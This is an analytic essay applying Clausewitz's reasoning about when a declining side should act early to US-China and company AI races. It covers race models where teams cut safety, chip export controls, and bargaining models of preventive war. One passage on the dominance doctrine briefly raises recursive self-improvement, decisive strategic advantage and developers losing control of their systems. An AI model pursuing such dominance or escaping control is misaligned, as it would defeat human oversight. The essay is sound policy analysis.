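# When expecting a better future position justifies moving early in AI capability races

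## Clausewitz on why a pause needs explaining

An AI capability race is a competition in which companies or states each try to build more capable AI systems than their rivals. The leading companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the states are chiefly the United States and China. A leading company may expect others to catch up as its methods spread, while a trailing state may expect the gap to widen, for instance because the leader's systems begin to do some of the research that produces better systems. Anyone who foresees such a change has to decide whether to speed up, obstruct the rival, carry on or stop before the change happens.

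The *rising side* is the party whose position relative to its rival will improve if neither acts now, and the *declining side* is the party whose position will worsen. *Leader* and *follower* refer only to who is ahead in AI capability today. A leader is the declining side if its advantage is shrinking and the rising side if its advantage is self-reinforcing. *Moving early* means speeding up one's own development, or obstructing the rival's, before the expected change in relative position.

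Reasoning of this kind is much older than AI, and a good deal of it comes from the study of war. In *On War*, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz asked why armies in the field spend so much of their time doing nothing. He died in 1831 with the book unfinished, and he wrote in a note that he considered only the first chapter of the first book complete. His main argument about pauses is in that chapter, so it is fair to treat it as his considered view. A looser version appears in the third book, and the eighth applies the same reasoning to the choice between attack and defence.

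### Why a balance of forces cannot explain a pause

Clausewitz accepts that every action takes time and that a slow commander needs longer than a quick one. He thinks only the remaining time, when neither army is doing anything, needs explaining. In the third book, he remarks that a baker heats his oven only if he has bread to put in it. Likewise, two sides that have gone to the expense of arming themselves would be expected to fight.

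Clausewitz argues that two parties that stay armed and do not make peace must still be hostile to each other, and that only the hope of a better moment later can hold a hostile party back. But the two are fighting over the same thing, so a moment that is better for one is worse for the other. At most one side can therefore have a motive to wait at any given time, and if one does, the other has an interest in acting before the better moment comes. In his example, a state has seized a province and wants nothing more. Its enemy will not accept the loss but has good grounds for waiting, because it expects to be in better condition to fight in four weeks. The conqueror, it seems, ought to go on fighting now so as not to give its enemy those four weeks.

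Clausewitz argues that a *balance of forces*, a state in which neither side has the stronger position, does not by itself explain why armies stand still. He calls this state equilibrium, and he allows that it might arise because the side that wants to change things has the stronger motive but the weaker means. What the two sides should do then depends on whether they expect the balance to last. If they expect it to last, neither has anything to gain by staying in the field, and they should make peace. If they expect it to shift, the shift will favour one of them, and the other should act first.

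The first branch is the weaker one. Two evenly matched enemies may both want peace and still fail to agree on it, perhaps because neither can trust the other to keep the terms. The bargaining model of war later made this difficulty precise. In the third book, Clausewitz gives a second reply that does not depend on peace being available. He argues that one party must be the political aggressor, since no war arises from defensive intentions on both sides. The aggressor wants something it does not have, so if circumstances are equal and will remain so, it only loses time by waiting.

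In the eighth book, Clausewitz makes attack the right course for a side that expects time to favour its enemy. A side that expects its own position to improve should defend and wait. His example is a small state that is in a contest with a much stronger power and foresees its position becoming worse every year. If war is inevitable, the small state should attack while its situation is furthest from the worst. He concedes that attacking brings it no advantage in itself and will probably increase the disparity of forces, so the only reason to attack is that its position will be worse later.

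The declining side therefore has reason to act. Expecting a better future position is by itself a reason to wait, so a rising side that moves early needs some further reason, such as a belief that its rival is about to strike or that its own position will improve only if it acts.

Clausewitz also insists that this choice does not depend on which side is stronger today. The small state is weak and time is against it. Yet in the preceding chapter he argues that time usually favours the side that has just been beaten, because envy and anxiety bring the loser new friends and loosen the winner's coalition, while the winner has to keep spending resources to hold what it took. He therefore advises that no conquest can be finished too soon. Since a weak side's prospects can be either worsening or improving, its weakness doesn't show whether time is on its side. Similarly, we cannot yet tell whether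 an AI company should hurry just from knowing that it leads.

### His explanations of real pauses

Clausewitz writes that standing still is plainly the normal condition of an army in the midst of war. Taken strictly, though, the argument implies that one side or the other always has reason to act, so war should run down without stopping, like a wound-up clock. To explain the pauses, he needed causes that could stop both sides at once, and he offered three.

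The most important reason for a pause is the strength of the defence. An army that attacks gives up the advantages of defending, and its enemy gains them. Clausewitz expresses this as arithmetic, noting that the difference between *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* is 2*b*. Suppose that A has a force worth 10, B has a force worth 8, and defending adds 3. If B attacks, A meets it with 13 against 8, a margin of 5. If A attacks, it brings 10 against 11 and is 1 short. Switching from defence to attack reduces A's margin by 6, twice the value of the defence. Although A is stronger, neither army would have the advantage if it attacked, so both are right to wait.

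How much this explains depends on how large *b* is. In the finished first chapter, Clausewitz calls the superiority of defence very great, greater than it may appear at first sight, and thinks it accounts for most periods of inaction. He was judging the warfare of his day, and a footnote in the English edition notes that he wrote before long-range weapons were introduced. A similar advantage may not exist between AI developers.

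The second cause is imperfect knowledge. A commander knows his own position but has only uncertain reports of the enemy's, so he may believe that the initiative lies with his opponent when it lies with him. Both commanders can then think it wise to wait, although one of them must be mistaken. Clausewitz recognizes that ignorance might just as well produce a rash attack as a needless delay. He argues that it causes delay on balance only because people are more inclined to overrate an opponent's strength than to underrate it.

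That extra premise does not transfer safely to other rivalries. A general who overrates the army in front of him holds back because he would have to fight it, but a company that overrates how close a competitor is to a breakthrough may hurry. The effect depends on whether the error concerns the rival's present strength or its future growth. By Clausewitz's own reasoning, an exaggerated fear of the rival's growth is a motive to act.

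The third cause is irresolution, by which Clausewitz means a dread of danger and responsibility that acts as a kind of inertia. He says that ordinary people grow heavier in war, and that an enterprise halts unless a commander of unusual temperament drives it or some great responsibility presses from above. The finished chapter explains standstills by defence and imperfect knowledge, not irresolution. Irresolution is also the hardest of the three causes to test, because an observer can nearly always describe a cautious decision as timid.

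Clausewitz admits that even together these causes would hardly account for the older European wars over minor interests, in which armies sat idle for nine-tenths of the time they were under arms. He attributes that idleness to weak motives. Governments with little to gain or fear would risk little, and the war shrank into an armed neutrality or a threatening posture in support of negotiations. The first chapter connects this with the strength of the defence, since the disadvantage of attacking more easily cancels a weak motive to act. Anyone explaining why an AI developer has paused, as several did in 2026, has a similar list of possible causes to consider, which does not include a balance between the competitors.

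### Loss from delay and the cost of moving first

The argument about defence rests on Clausewitz's distinction between wanting to be attacked now and wanting to attack now. If A would rather fight in four weeks than today, then B would rather have A attack it today. It does not follow that B should attack A today, which Clausewitz calls "something totally different". B could do worse by forcing an early decision, even if it wants one.

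Some invented numbers make the point concrete. Let B's chances of prevailing be these:

| What happens | B's chance of prevailing |
|---|---|
| A attacks now | 0.65 |
| A attacks in four weeks | 0.50 |
| B attacks now | 0.40 |

B's chance of holding out against an attack falls by 15 percentage points over the four weeks, so B would prefer A to attack now. But A waits, because its chance of success is 0.35 if it attacks now and 0.50 if it attacks in four weeks. B waits too, because its chance is 0.40 if it attacks now and 0.50 if it waits to be attacked. Neither side attacks for four weeks, even though B's position is visibly getting worse.

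If B's chance of success from attacking at once is instead 0.60 and everything else stays the same, attacking beats waiting by 10 percentage points, so B should attack.

In general, suppose B's chance is *h* if A attacks now, *k* if A attacks later, and *m* if B attacks now. B should attack when *m* is greater than *k*, or equivalently when *h* − *k* is greater than *h* − *m*. The first difference, *h* − *k*, is the loss from delay. The second, *h* − *m*, is the *loss from moving first*, which is what a party gives up by taking the initiative instead of waiting to respond. The declining side should act when the loss from delay exceeds the loss from moving first. In the first version of the example, the loss from delay is 0.15 and the loss from moving first is 0.25, so B waits. In the second, the loss from moving first has dropped to 0.05, so B attacks.

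Applying the rule correctly means counting the loss from delay up to the date when the matter will actually be settled. If B's position keeps worsening at the same pace and A can wait eight weeks to attack, B's chance of holding out will fall to 0.35. Attacking now, with a 0.40 chance of success, is then B's better choice, though it was the worse one when B expected the attack in four weeks. A declining side therefore has a stronger case for acting early when its rival can wait longer. If it considers only whether one more week would hurt, it can keep concluding that it wouldn't until it is too late to act.

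The comparison also assumes that the fight will come. Clausewitz states this condition when he says that the small state should attack *if* war is inevitable. In the version where attacking gives B 0.60, suppose that A might never attack, and that B would then keep everything it has. Waiting is worth 0.50 if the attack comes and 1 if it does not, so B does better by attacking only if it puts the chance of A's attack above 80 percent. At 70 percent, waiting is worth 0.65, and B should wait despite its decline. The calculation leaves out the losses from fighting, which would raise the threshold further.

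### Preventive and preemptive action

People often confuse two kinds of early action in public debate, and the rule helps to separate them. *Preventive action* is acting now because one expects the rival to be stronger later, while *preemptive action* is acting now because one believes the rival is about to act. Colin Gray (2007), in *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines*, complained that American officials and commentators had confused the two in the years after the attacks of September 2001. He defines preemption as action against an enemy that has already decided on war and whose attack is under way or very credibly imminent. Prevention is a choice, made out of fear of what will happen otherwise. Gray adds that judging a threat involves more guesswork the more distant it is.

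Clausewitz's argument concerns prevention, which is justified when *m* is greater than *k*, the chance of holding out later. Preemption is justified only when *m* is greater than *h*, because the alternative is to be attacked today. That requires striking first to be an advantage in itself, which it isn't in either version of the example. If B learned that an attack was due tomorrow, it should dig in and defend, with a 0.65 chance of holding out. Clausewitz reaches the same result for his small state. If it is certain that the enemy will advance, it may stand on the defensive and gain a first advantage, since it no longer risks losing time.

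Gray holds that preventive war differs from other war only in its timing, so Clausewitz has already explained it adequately. This is only half right, because Clausewitz supplies the motive but leaves open how a government should estimate the quantities involved. Gray himself says that the assessment is a matter of losses and gains, or of guesswork about them. The motive also doesn't have to lead to an attack. According to an article in Military Strategy Magazine on the German chancellor Bismarck and preventive war, fear of a rising rival gives leaders a strong incentive to act while they can, but most declining states have responded by counter-balancing, which means buying more weapons and conscripting more soldiers. An AI developer that speeds up its own work is closer to a state that counter-balances, while one that obstructs its rival is closer to a preventive attacker. The drawbacks of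 moving first can differ greatly between these two courses.

### Two meanings of equilibrium

The word equilibrium is confusing here because game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, uses it in a different sense. A *game-theoretic equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing its strategy alone. The parties need not be equally strong or at rest.

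The first version of the example is an equilibrium in this sense, because B does best by waiting if A will wait four weeks, and A does best by waiting if B will wait. Yet their forces are not balanced, since B is better placed today and is losing that advantage. Conversely, two equal armies will not stand still if whichever strikes first gains by it. Robert Trager's *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024) uses a formal model of war to study how peace depends on the advantage of attack over defence, the same quantity that Clausewitz relied on. As the advantage shifts from extreme defence to extreme offence, the game moves out of a peaceful equilibrium.

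When Clausewitz denies that equilibrium can explain a pause, he means a balance of forces. He does not deny that both sides may be doing the best they can by waiting, and his own explanation from the strength of the defence is of exactly that kind. His usage is not entirely consistent, however. In a later chapter of the third book, he calls any state of rest an equilibrium, taking into account all relations and interests as well as the armed forces, and contrasts it with the tension that begins when one party sets itself a new aim and the other opposes it. There he uses the word to name the pause without explaining why it occurred.

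### The standard race model has no clock

Formal work on AI races developed separately, around a model that does use equilibrium in the game-theoretic sense. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) set out the model as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. It is still often cited, for example in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which discusses how racing takes time and resources away from safety research.

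In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

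When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* times the enmity *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of *ε*, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. Gain and loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and no team then wants to change its safety level alone. If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, each team chooses half of full safety and the chance of disaster is one half. With five teams, it is four fifths. If the enmity between two teams is halved, with *μ* still at 1, both choose complete safety and the chance of disaster is zero.

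Armstrong and colleagues also found that information increases the risk. For the same two teams at full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds if each team knows its own capability, and is the same if both capabilities are public. Clausewitz also thought that ignorance restrains people on the whole, but for largely different reasons. His commanders hold back because they overestimate the enemy. The teams in the model never misjudge anything, and ignorance makes them safer because no team knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind.

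In the public case, the top team chooses more safety when its lead is larger. If Δ is the gap in capability between the top team and the second, and *e* is the level of enmity, the top team chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader with a gap of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.6, and a leader with a gap of 0.2 chooses 0.2.

Suppose a leader has a gap of 0.6 today and expects it to be 0.2 in a year. This is the situation of Clausewitz's declining side, and the model does not cover it. One can solve the game for each gap, but these are two separate games, and no team in either chooses between the dates. Capabilities are fixed before anyone moves, and the race ends once each team has made a single choice about safety. Because no team can act later, the loss from delay is undefined and the rule from the previous pages cannot be applied. Teams also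 cannot obstruct one another. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) accordingly describes the model as a static game. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge the simplification in a footnote, where they mention that one could have a dynamic process instead of "rushing straight to the Nash equilibrium". They do describe a ratchet, in which teams gradually reduce their precautions if the race takes some time, but this is only a way the teams might reach the equilibrium, and their relative capabilities do not change during it.

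These omissions are not faults in a model meant to show why competitors cut corners, but they mean that a finding such as "more teams, more danger" cannot settle whether a particular company should move this year or next. Later work has added some of what is missing. *To regulate or not* (2019) divides the race into a number of development rounds, which gives it a length. Safe participants pay a cost and advance at speed 1, while unsafe ones avoid the cost and advance faster. Positions therefore shift because of how the participants choose to develop, whereas Clausewitz begins with a shift that will come if nobody acts. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms facing a common danger choose how fast to advance, which comes closer to a decision about timing. Economists have also long studied timing games, in which the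 only choice is when to move.

Some evidence suggests that position matters to people as well as to models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people choosing between safe and unsafe development respond mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk, or the state of the race. It found that falling behind drives unsafe choices. This fits the idea that a worsening position pushes people to act, although being behind now is not the same as expecting to be further behind later.

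### Carrying the argument over to AI

Clausewitz wrote about armies, so applying his account of pauses to AI developers extends it. Christine Ye's student paper *On War: Clausewitz, Great Power Competition, and the Superintelligence Arms Race* (2024) also applies Clausewitz to AI, but it mainly uses his argument about escalation and does not discuss his argument that a pause needs explaining. Clausewitz held that war tends in theory towards extremes but falls short of them in practice, because it is never an isolated act, never a single short blow, and never final in its result. Ye argues that sufficiently advanced AI could remove all three restraints. She takes the idea of preventive war from a textbook account of rationalist theories of war. In her version, the state that is currently stronger acts early to weaken a rival that is gaining on it, which is one case of a declining side acting.

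The extension's weak point is its premise that whatever helps one side hurts the other. Clausewitz calls this relation polarity and limits it strictly to cases like a battle, where both sides strive to win and one side's victory rules out the other's. Polarity holds between competing AI developers for some prizes, such as being first, but not for a disaster that would harm them both. Even at full enmity in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where a team gets nothing from its rival's success, a disaster is worth nothing to either team, so both can still lose. When such an outcome is possible, two hostile parties can both have a reason to wait at the same time, and Clausewitz's proof that only one side can have such a reason fails.

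## The case for the leader to act before its lead shrinks

A leader that expects its rival to catch up is in the position of Clausewitz's declining side, however strong it is today. Three Americans have made the best-known arguments that the United States is in this position relative to China and should widen its lead while it can. They disagree about what threatens the lead, and therefore about what to do first.

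Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, made the official case in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), a speech given three weeks before the main chip controls. He said that earlier export policy had followed a "sliding scale", which required staying only a couple of generations ahead, but that the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. A sliding scale lets the rival buy what the leader had a couple of generations ago, so the gap between the rival's imports and the leader's chips does not grow. If the leader bans everything above a fixed level, that gap widens as its own chips improve.

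*The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the Gulf War, when the coalition had 292 deaths and Iraq had tens of thousands. He doesn't expect chip controls alone to preserve the lead, because he thinks China can make adequate chips itself, build power stations faster than the United States, and steal the key algorithms from poorly guarded American companies. His most urgent demand is therefore that those companies tighten their security.

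Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, treats access to chips as the deciding factor. He published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released models that came close to American ones on some tasks at lower cost. He expected AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips, which American companies would have. If Chinese companies had them too, he expected a bipolar world, in which China might still pull ahead by directing more of its talent and capital to military uses. If they didn't, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time, and they might turn that lead into a lasting one. Amodei thinks that only well-enforced export controls can keep China from getting the chips. He has a commercial interest in this conclusion because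 Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, while the chipmaker Nvidia has a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion.

Amodei still firmly opposes selling advanced AI chips to China. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) reports that he compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, although later that year he also called on the industry to coordinate its pace. In *The Tech High Ground* (2026), Sullivan now writes that the contest with China has no end date and that being first to a breakthrough is no longer enough, but he still calls relaxing the chip controls a voluntary surrender of a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner later founded an AI investment fund, according to a course page from Aalborg University, and his 2024 essay remains the usual reference for his view.

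### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on three assumptions: the lead is temporary, capability compounds, and acting is easier now than later. The first two are in tension. If capability were already compounding in the leader's favour, the leader would be the rising side and could wait. If it never compounded, a bigger lead would give only a temporary advantage. The case for hurrying is strongest if the lead is eroding now but whoever is ahead at some later date can stay ahead. The leader is then the declining side until that date and the rising side afterwards, so it wants the largest possible lead by then.

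*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the reasoning behind that later date the dominance doctrine. According to this doctrine, AI systems will at some point do most of the research that produces more capable AI systems, which is known as *recursive self-improvement*. Progress then accelerates, and the gap between the leader and everyone else can only grow. The leader applies its systems to weapons and gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The doctrine assumes that the leader can control its systems. Those who doubt this expect the race to end in disaster for the winner as well.

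The gap in capability can grow even if the follower never falls further behind in time. Suppose the follower is always six months behind and capability, on some measure, doubles once a year. The leader's systems are then about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If capability doubles every month instead, they are 64 times as capable. This is why Aschenbrenner can argue that a lead of months might be decisive during rapid self-improvement, even if the same lead meant little before. But if slow experiments or a shortage of chips keep the doubling time long, the capability gap stays small.

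Chips give a concrete reason for the third assumption, that acting is easier now than later, because they keep working after they are sold. If the leader sold freely and then imposed a ban at the last moment, the rival could no longer add to its stock through imports, but it would keep every chip it had already bought. With rented computing power, a data centre can cut off the customer on the day the leader decides it must. The leader therefore loses less by waiting to restrict rentals than by waiting to restrict sales, as long as it can enforce the cut-off.

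### Speeding up and slowing the rival

Sullivan's 2022 speech recommended both speeding up American progress and slowing the rival's, through export controls, $52 billion for the American chip industry, and easier immigration for scientists and engineers. Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* (2026) puts speeding up first and calls a renewed inflow of foreign talent the most important single step.

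A leader that speeds up reaches dangerous capabilities sooner and has less time to prepare for them, whereas slowing the rival doesn't change the leader's own schedule. This matters for Aschenbrenner's argument because he wants a long lead partly so that developers can use some of it for safety. He thinks they may have to delay for something like six months during rapid self-improvement to make sure their systems are safe. A developer with a two-year lead could do that and still be 18 months ahead, while one with a two-month lead would end up four months behind. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the top team likewise chooses more safety when its lead is larger. Part of the case for acting early is therefore that it would let the leader pause later without falling behind, though the leader might still decline to pause.

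In early 2025, ChinaTalk asked Amodei how he could support export controls after years of warning about races. He replied that the two positions don't really conflict, and that he worried about the United States and China being equally matched.

A simple example shows how delay leaves the leader with a smaller lead. Suppose the follower is 12 months behind, meaning that it is where the leader was 12 months ago, and both advance at the same pace. Export controls then cut the follower's speed by a third. Each year it covers ground that took the leader eight months, so the lead grows by four months. After three years the lead is 24 months. If the leader imposes the controls a year late, the lead is only 20 months at that point, and it stays four months shorter than it would have been.

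The leader loses more by delaying when the follower is catching up. The last column below assumes that, without controls, the follower would advance a quarter faster than the leader.

| | Lead after three years, equal pace | Lead after three years, follower a quarter faster |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 12 months | 3 months |
| Controls now | 24 months | 18 months |
| Controls a year late | 20 months | 13 months |

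In each case, a leader that waits a year forfeits a third of the progress the follower would have made in that year, which is four months if the follower keeps pace and five if it is faster.

The one-third reduction is an invented figure, and it would be hard to achieve year after year. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that better methods and hardware were cutting the cost of a given level of AI capability by a factor of about four each year. At that rate, a developer with a quarter of the leader's computing power could match the leader's present systems in about a year if it had equally good ideas, and sooner if it was also adding chips. So if the ratio of the leader's computing power to the follower's stays fixed, the delay stays roughly fixed too. For the lead to grow by four months every year, that ratio would have to grow by about 60 percent a year.

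### US chip controls since October 2022

In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports to China of the most capable AI chips and equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia, the dominant supplier, could not legally sell its H100 there. It could sell the H800, a version modified to stay within the limits, until an update in October 2023 banned that too. The weaker H20 was still legal when Amodei wrote his essay, and he wanted it banned.

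The H800 was legal to export to China for a year before it was banned, which is an example of acting late. According to reports Amodei cites, DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. He believes the H800s probably reached China before the ban, which could not recover chips already delivered.

Chip export policy loosened under President Trump. CNAS's *How the United States Can Win the Global Tech Race* (2025) records that the administration scrapped the AI diffusion rule, Biden's sweeping set of chip export controls. In mid-2025 the administration allowed H20 sales to China, and in December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, a considerably stronger Hopper chip. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With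 Restrictions* (2026) put the H200 roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, which remained off limits. The new policy is close to the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected.

According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the new policy capped exports to China at half the quantity shipped to American customers and required the chips to pass independent testing in the United States, where they incurred a 25 percent tariff.

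Few of the chips arrived, mainly because of decisions in Beijing. By May 2026 Washington had cleared ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026), but the firms held back after guidance from their own government. In July, the American official in charge of export controls told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent began in August. By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 chips each, while about 600,000 remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

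On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from remotely using advanced American chips in data centres in other countries. The next day, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping Hopper data-centre chips to China, without saying why or whether the halt was permanent. As of 18 November, American rules still allowed sales of the H20 and H200, both Hopper chips, to vetted buyers and still barred sales of the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

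### What the controls have done to Chinese computing power

The published figures measure different things, and none isolates the effect of American policy. Amodei compared chip stocks. He started from the reported 50,000 chips at DeepSeek and guessed that the major American AI companies had two to three times as many. If costs fall fourfold a year, that shortage would delay DeepSeek by about six to ten months at most. He judged that DeepSeek's model trailed American ones by a similar margin, seven to ten months. But his comparison covered only one Chinese company, an unusually capable one, and he could not confirm its chip count. He also expected the gap to grow greatly with the next generation of data centres.

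In a summer 2025 interview with Sullivan on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host, Nathan Labenz, cited a larger figure. He said the export-control researcher Lennart Heim hoped the United States could run at least ten times as many AI workers as China. By the same conversion, a tenfold shortage of computing power would mean a delay of up to 20 months. However, the tenfold figure is a second-hand account of what the controls might achieve, and Sullivan declined to endorse it.

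Sales figures are firmer but cover only licensed chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending on 25 October 2026, about 2 percent of its data-centre revenue. Renting chips abroad may have mattered far more. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule on remote access could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue over the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is roughly five to six times the annual rate of the licensed sales, though a forecast of lost revenue gives only a rough idea of how much computing power Chinese customers were renting. Still, it suggests that for four years export controls left open a larger route than the licensed sales Washington and Beijing were arguing about. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said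 that the new rule "sets everyone back in China".

Smuggling is harder to measure. The Indian Express describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The patterns suggest that developers trained these models on banned Blackwell chips, but they don't show how many chips the developers used. Amodei argues that a company can hide tens of thousands of chips worth $1 billion but would struggle to hide purchases worth $10 billion or $100 billion.

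The American controls have made advanced chips scarcer and harder for Chinese developers to obtain, but the evidence doesn't show that they have slowed those developers by a third or any other particular amount. The Chinese government itself kept the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong out of the country's data centres, so attributing the whole 2026 shortage to the controls would overstate their effect.

### Whether controls shorten the advantage they protect

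The main objection is that a rival cut off from foreign chips will build its own chip industry, leaving the leader without sales or leverage. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. By August 2026, James was reporting in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that domestic chips had captured the Chinese market.

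Sullivan replies in his 2026 essay that China's leaders had made a domestic chip industry a top national priority, and spent heavily on it, before anyone in Washington considered the controls. That shows they had the ambition anyway, but not that the controls left the speed of the effort unchanged. A government can pay for factories, but chipmakers also need customers, and the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

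The H200 gives Sullivan some further support. When the United States offered China this strong chip, the Chinese government limited imports, even though its companies were short of computing power. If American sales kept China dependent, the offer should have slowed its move to domestic chips. By 2026, at least, selling chips had not created the dependence that Huang hoped for. But this came after more than three years of controls, which had given Beijing good reason to distrust American supply, so we can't infer from it what China would have done without them.

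How quickly China can replace the missing imports depends on the cost and quantity of its own chips. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that Huawei's Ascend 910B cost about $17,000 and performed about as well as Nvidia's older A100, while an H100 cost $20,000 to $25,000 and performed about three times as well. The same computing power therefore cost two to two and a half times as much with Chinese chips. Since chips make up only 50 to 60 percent of the cost of a data centre, the whole facility would cost less than twice as much if other costs were the same, which a determined government could afford. Amodei thought China might be unable to make enough of these chips, and he pointed out that there was no notable cluster of them outside the country. Neither man's figures reflect Chinese production in 2026.

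Even if the controls speed up China's chip industry, they don't necessarily shorten the American lead. In the earlier example, three years of controls add 12 months to the lead. If Chinese chips then make up the whole shortage and the follower returns to the pace it would have had without the controls, the leader keeps the extra 12 months. To erase them, the follower has to advance faster than it would have had it kept buying American chips. If its new industry makes it 10 percent faster, it recovers 1.2 months a year and needs ten years to cancel the gain. If it becomes 25 percent faster, it needs four years.

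The objection is therefore much stronger in a long contest than in a short one. Amodei can largely answer it, because he expected the decisive systems by 2027 and a Chinese chip industry that matured in the 2030s would come too late. That answer fails if those systems take another decade. Sullivan now describes a contest without an end date, so he has to show that China's industry would have grown about as fast without the controls. His evidence about Beijing's earlier ambitions does not show that.

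## The case for the follower to act before the leader pulls away

If China's leaders shared Aschenbrenner's view that whoever is ahead when AI systems begin to improve themselves will pull away, they would have reason to act before then. China may be catching up today, but from that point on it would fall further behind. It could speed up its own work, though a shortage of chips may keep it from speeding up enough. It could also obstruct the leader, by force if necessary.

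Using force takes resources, and the victim may hit back. If both governments can foresee roughly how a fight would go, they ought to be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Anyone who expects the follower to attack therefore has to explain why the two governments would fail to reach one. Clausewitz doesn't help much with this, because he starts from two parties that are already armed and hostile.

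### Why two rational rivals may fail to agree

The usual explanation comes from the *bargaining model of war*, which James Fearon set out in a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*. The model assumes that fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. Suppose a declining side, D, and a rising side, R, dispute something worth 10. D would win a war with probability 0.7, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 1 by fighting. On average, war would leave D with 6 and R with 2, with the other 2 destroyed. Both sides would therefore do better with any peaceful division that gives D between 6 and 8. Such a range exists however unequal the two sides are. If D's chance of winning were 0.9, the range would be between 8 and 10.

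Fearon asked what could stop rational governments from agreeing on such a division. They might disagree about the odds, because each knows its own strength and determination better than its rival does and has a reason to exaggerate them. They might also face a *commitment problem*, in which a bargain both would prefer fails because one side cannot commit to keeping it once it is stronger. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell showed that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of commitment problem that earlier writers had treated separately.

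Commitment problems matter most for the follower's case because they can cause a war even when neither side is mistaken about anything. But a shift in power can cause war this way only if it is large compared with the costs of fighting. A two-stage version of the model shows how large it must be.

### How large a shift it takes

Let the disputed stake be worth 1 in every period, forever. The *discount factor*, *d*, is the value today of receiving 1 in the next period. At *d* = 0.9, the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, as before. D's chance of winning a war is *p1* today and *p2* from the next period onwards. The winner of a war keeps the stake for good, but D and R lose the one-off amounts *cD* and *cR* by fighting, whoever wins.

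If D fights today, it can expect *p1*/(1 − *d*) − *cD*.

If D keeps the peace, R can give D at most the whole of today's stake, worth 1. From the next period R is stronger, and it won't accept less than it could then get by fighting, which is (1 − *p2*)/(1 − *d*) − *cR*. That leaves D at most *p2*/(1 − *d*) + *cR*, which is worth *d* times as much today because D has to wait a period for it.

D does better by fighting if war today is worth more than the best peace R would keep to. Multiplying both by (1 − *d*) and rearranging gives the condition:

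*p1* − *d* × *p2* > (1 − *d*)(1 + *cD* + *d* × *cR*)

The left side grows with the fall in D's chance of winning. The right side is the threshold this fall has to exceed, and it rises with both D's and R's costs of war. R's costs matter because R would still make a concession in the next period to avoid a war, and D can hold out for that concession.

With *d* = 0.9, the condition gives these results:

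| D's chance of winning, today and later | Cost of war to each side | *p1* − *d* × *p2* | Threshold | Value to D of war today | Value to D of the best peace | Does D fight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, then 0.3 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 6.0 | 4.6 | Yes |
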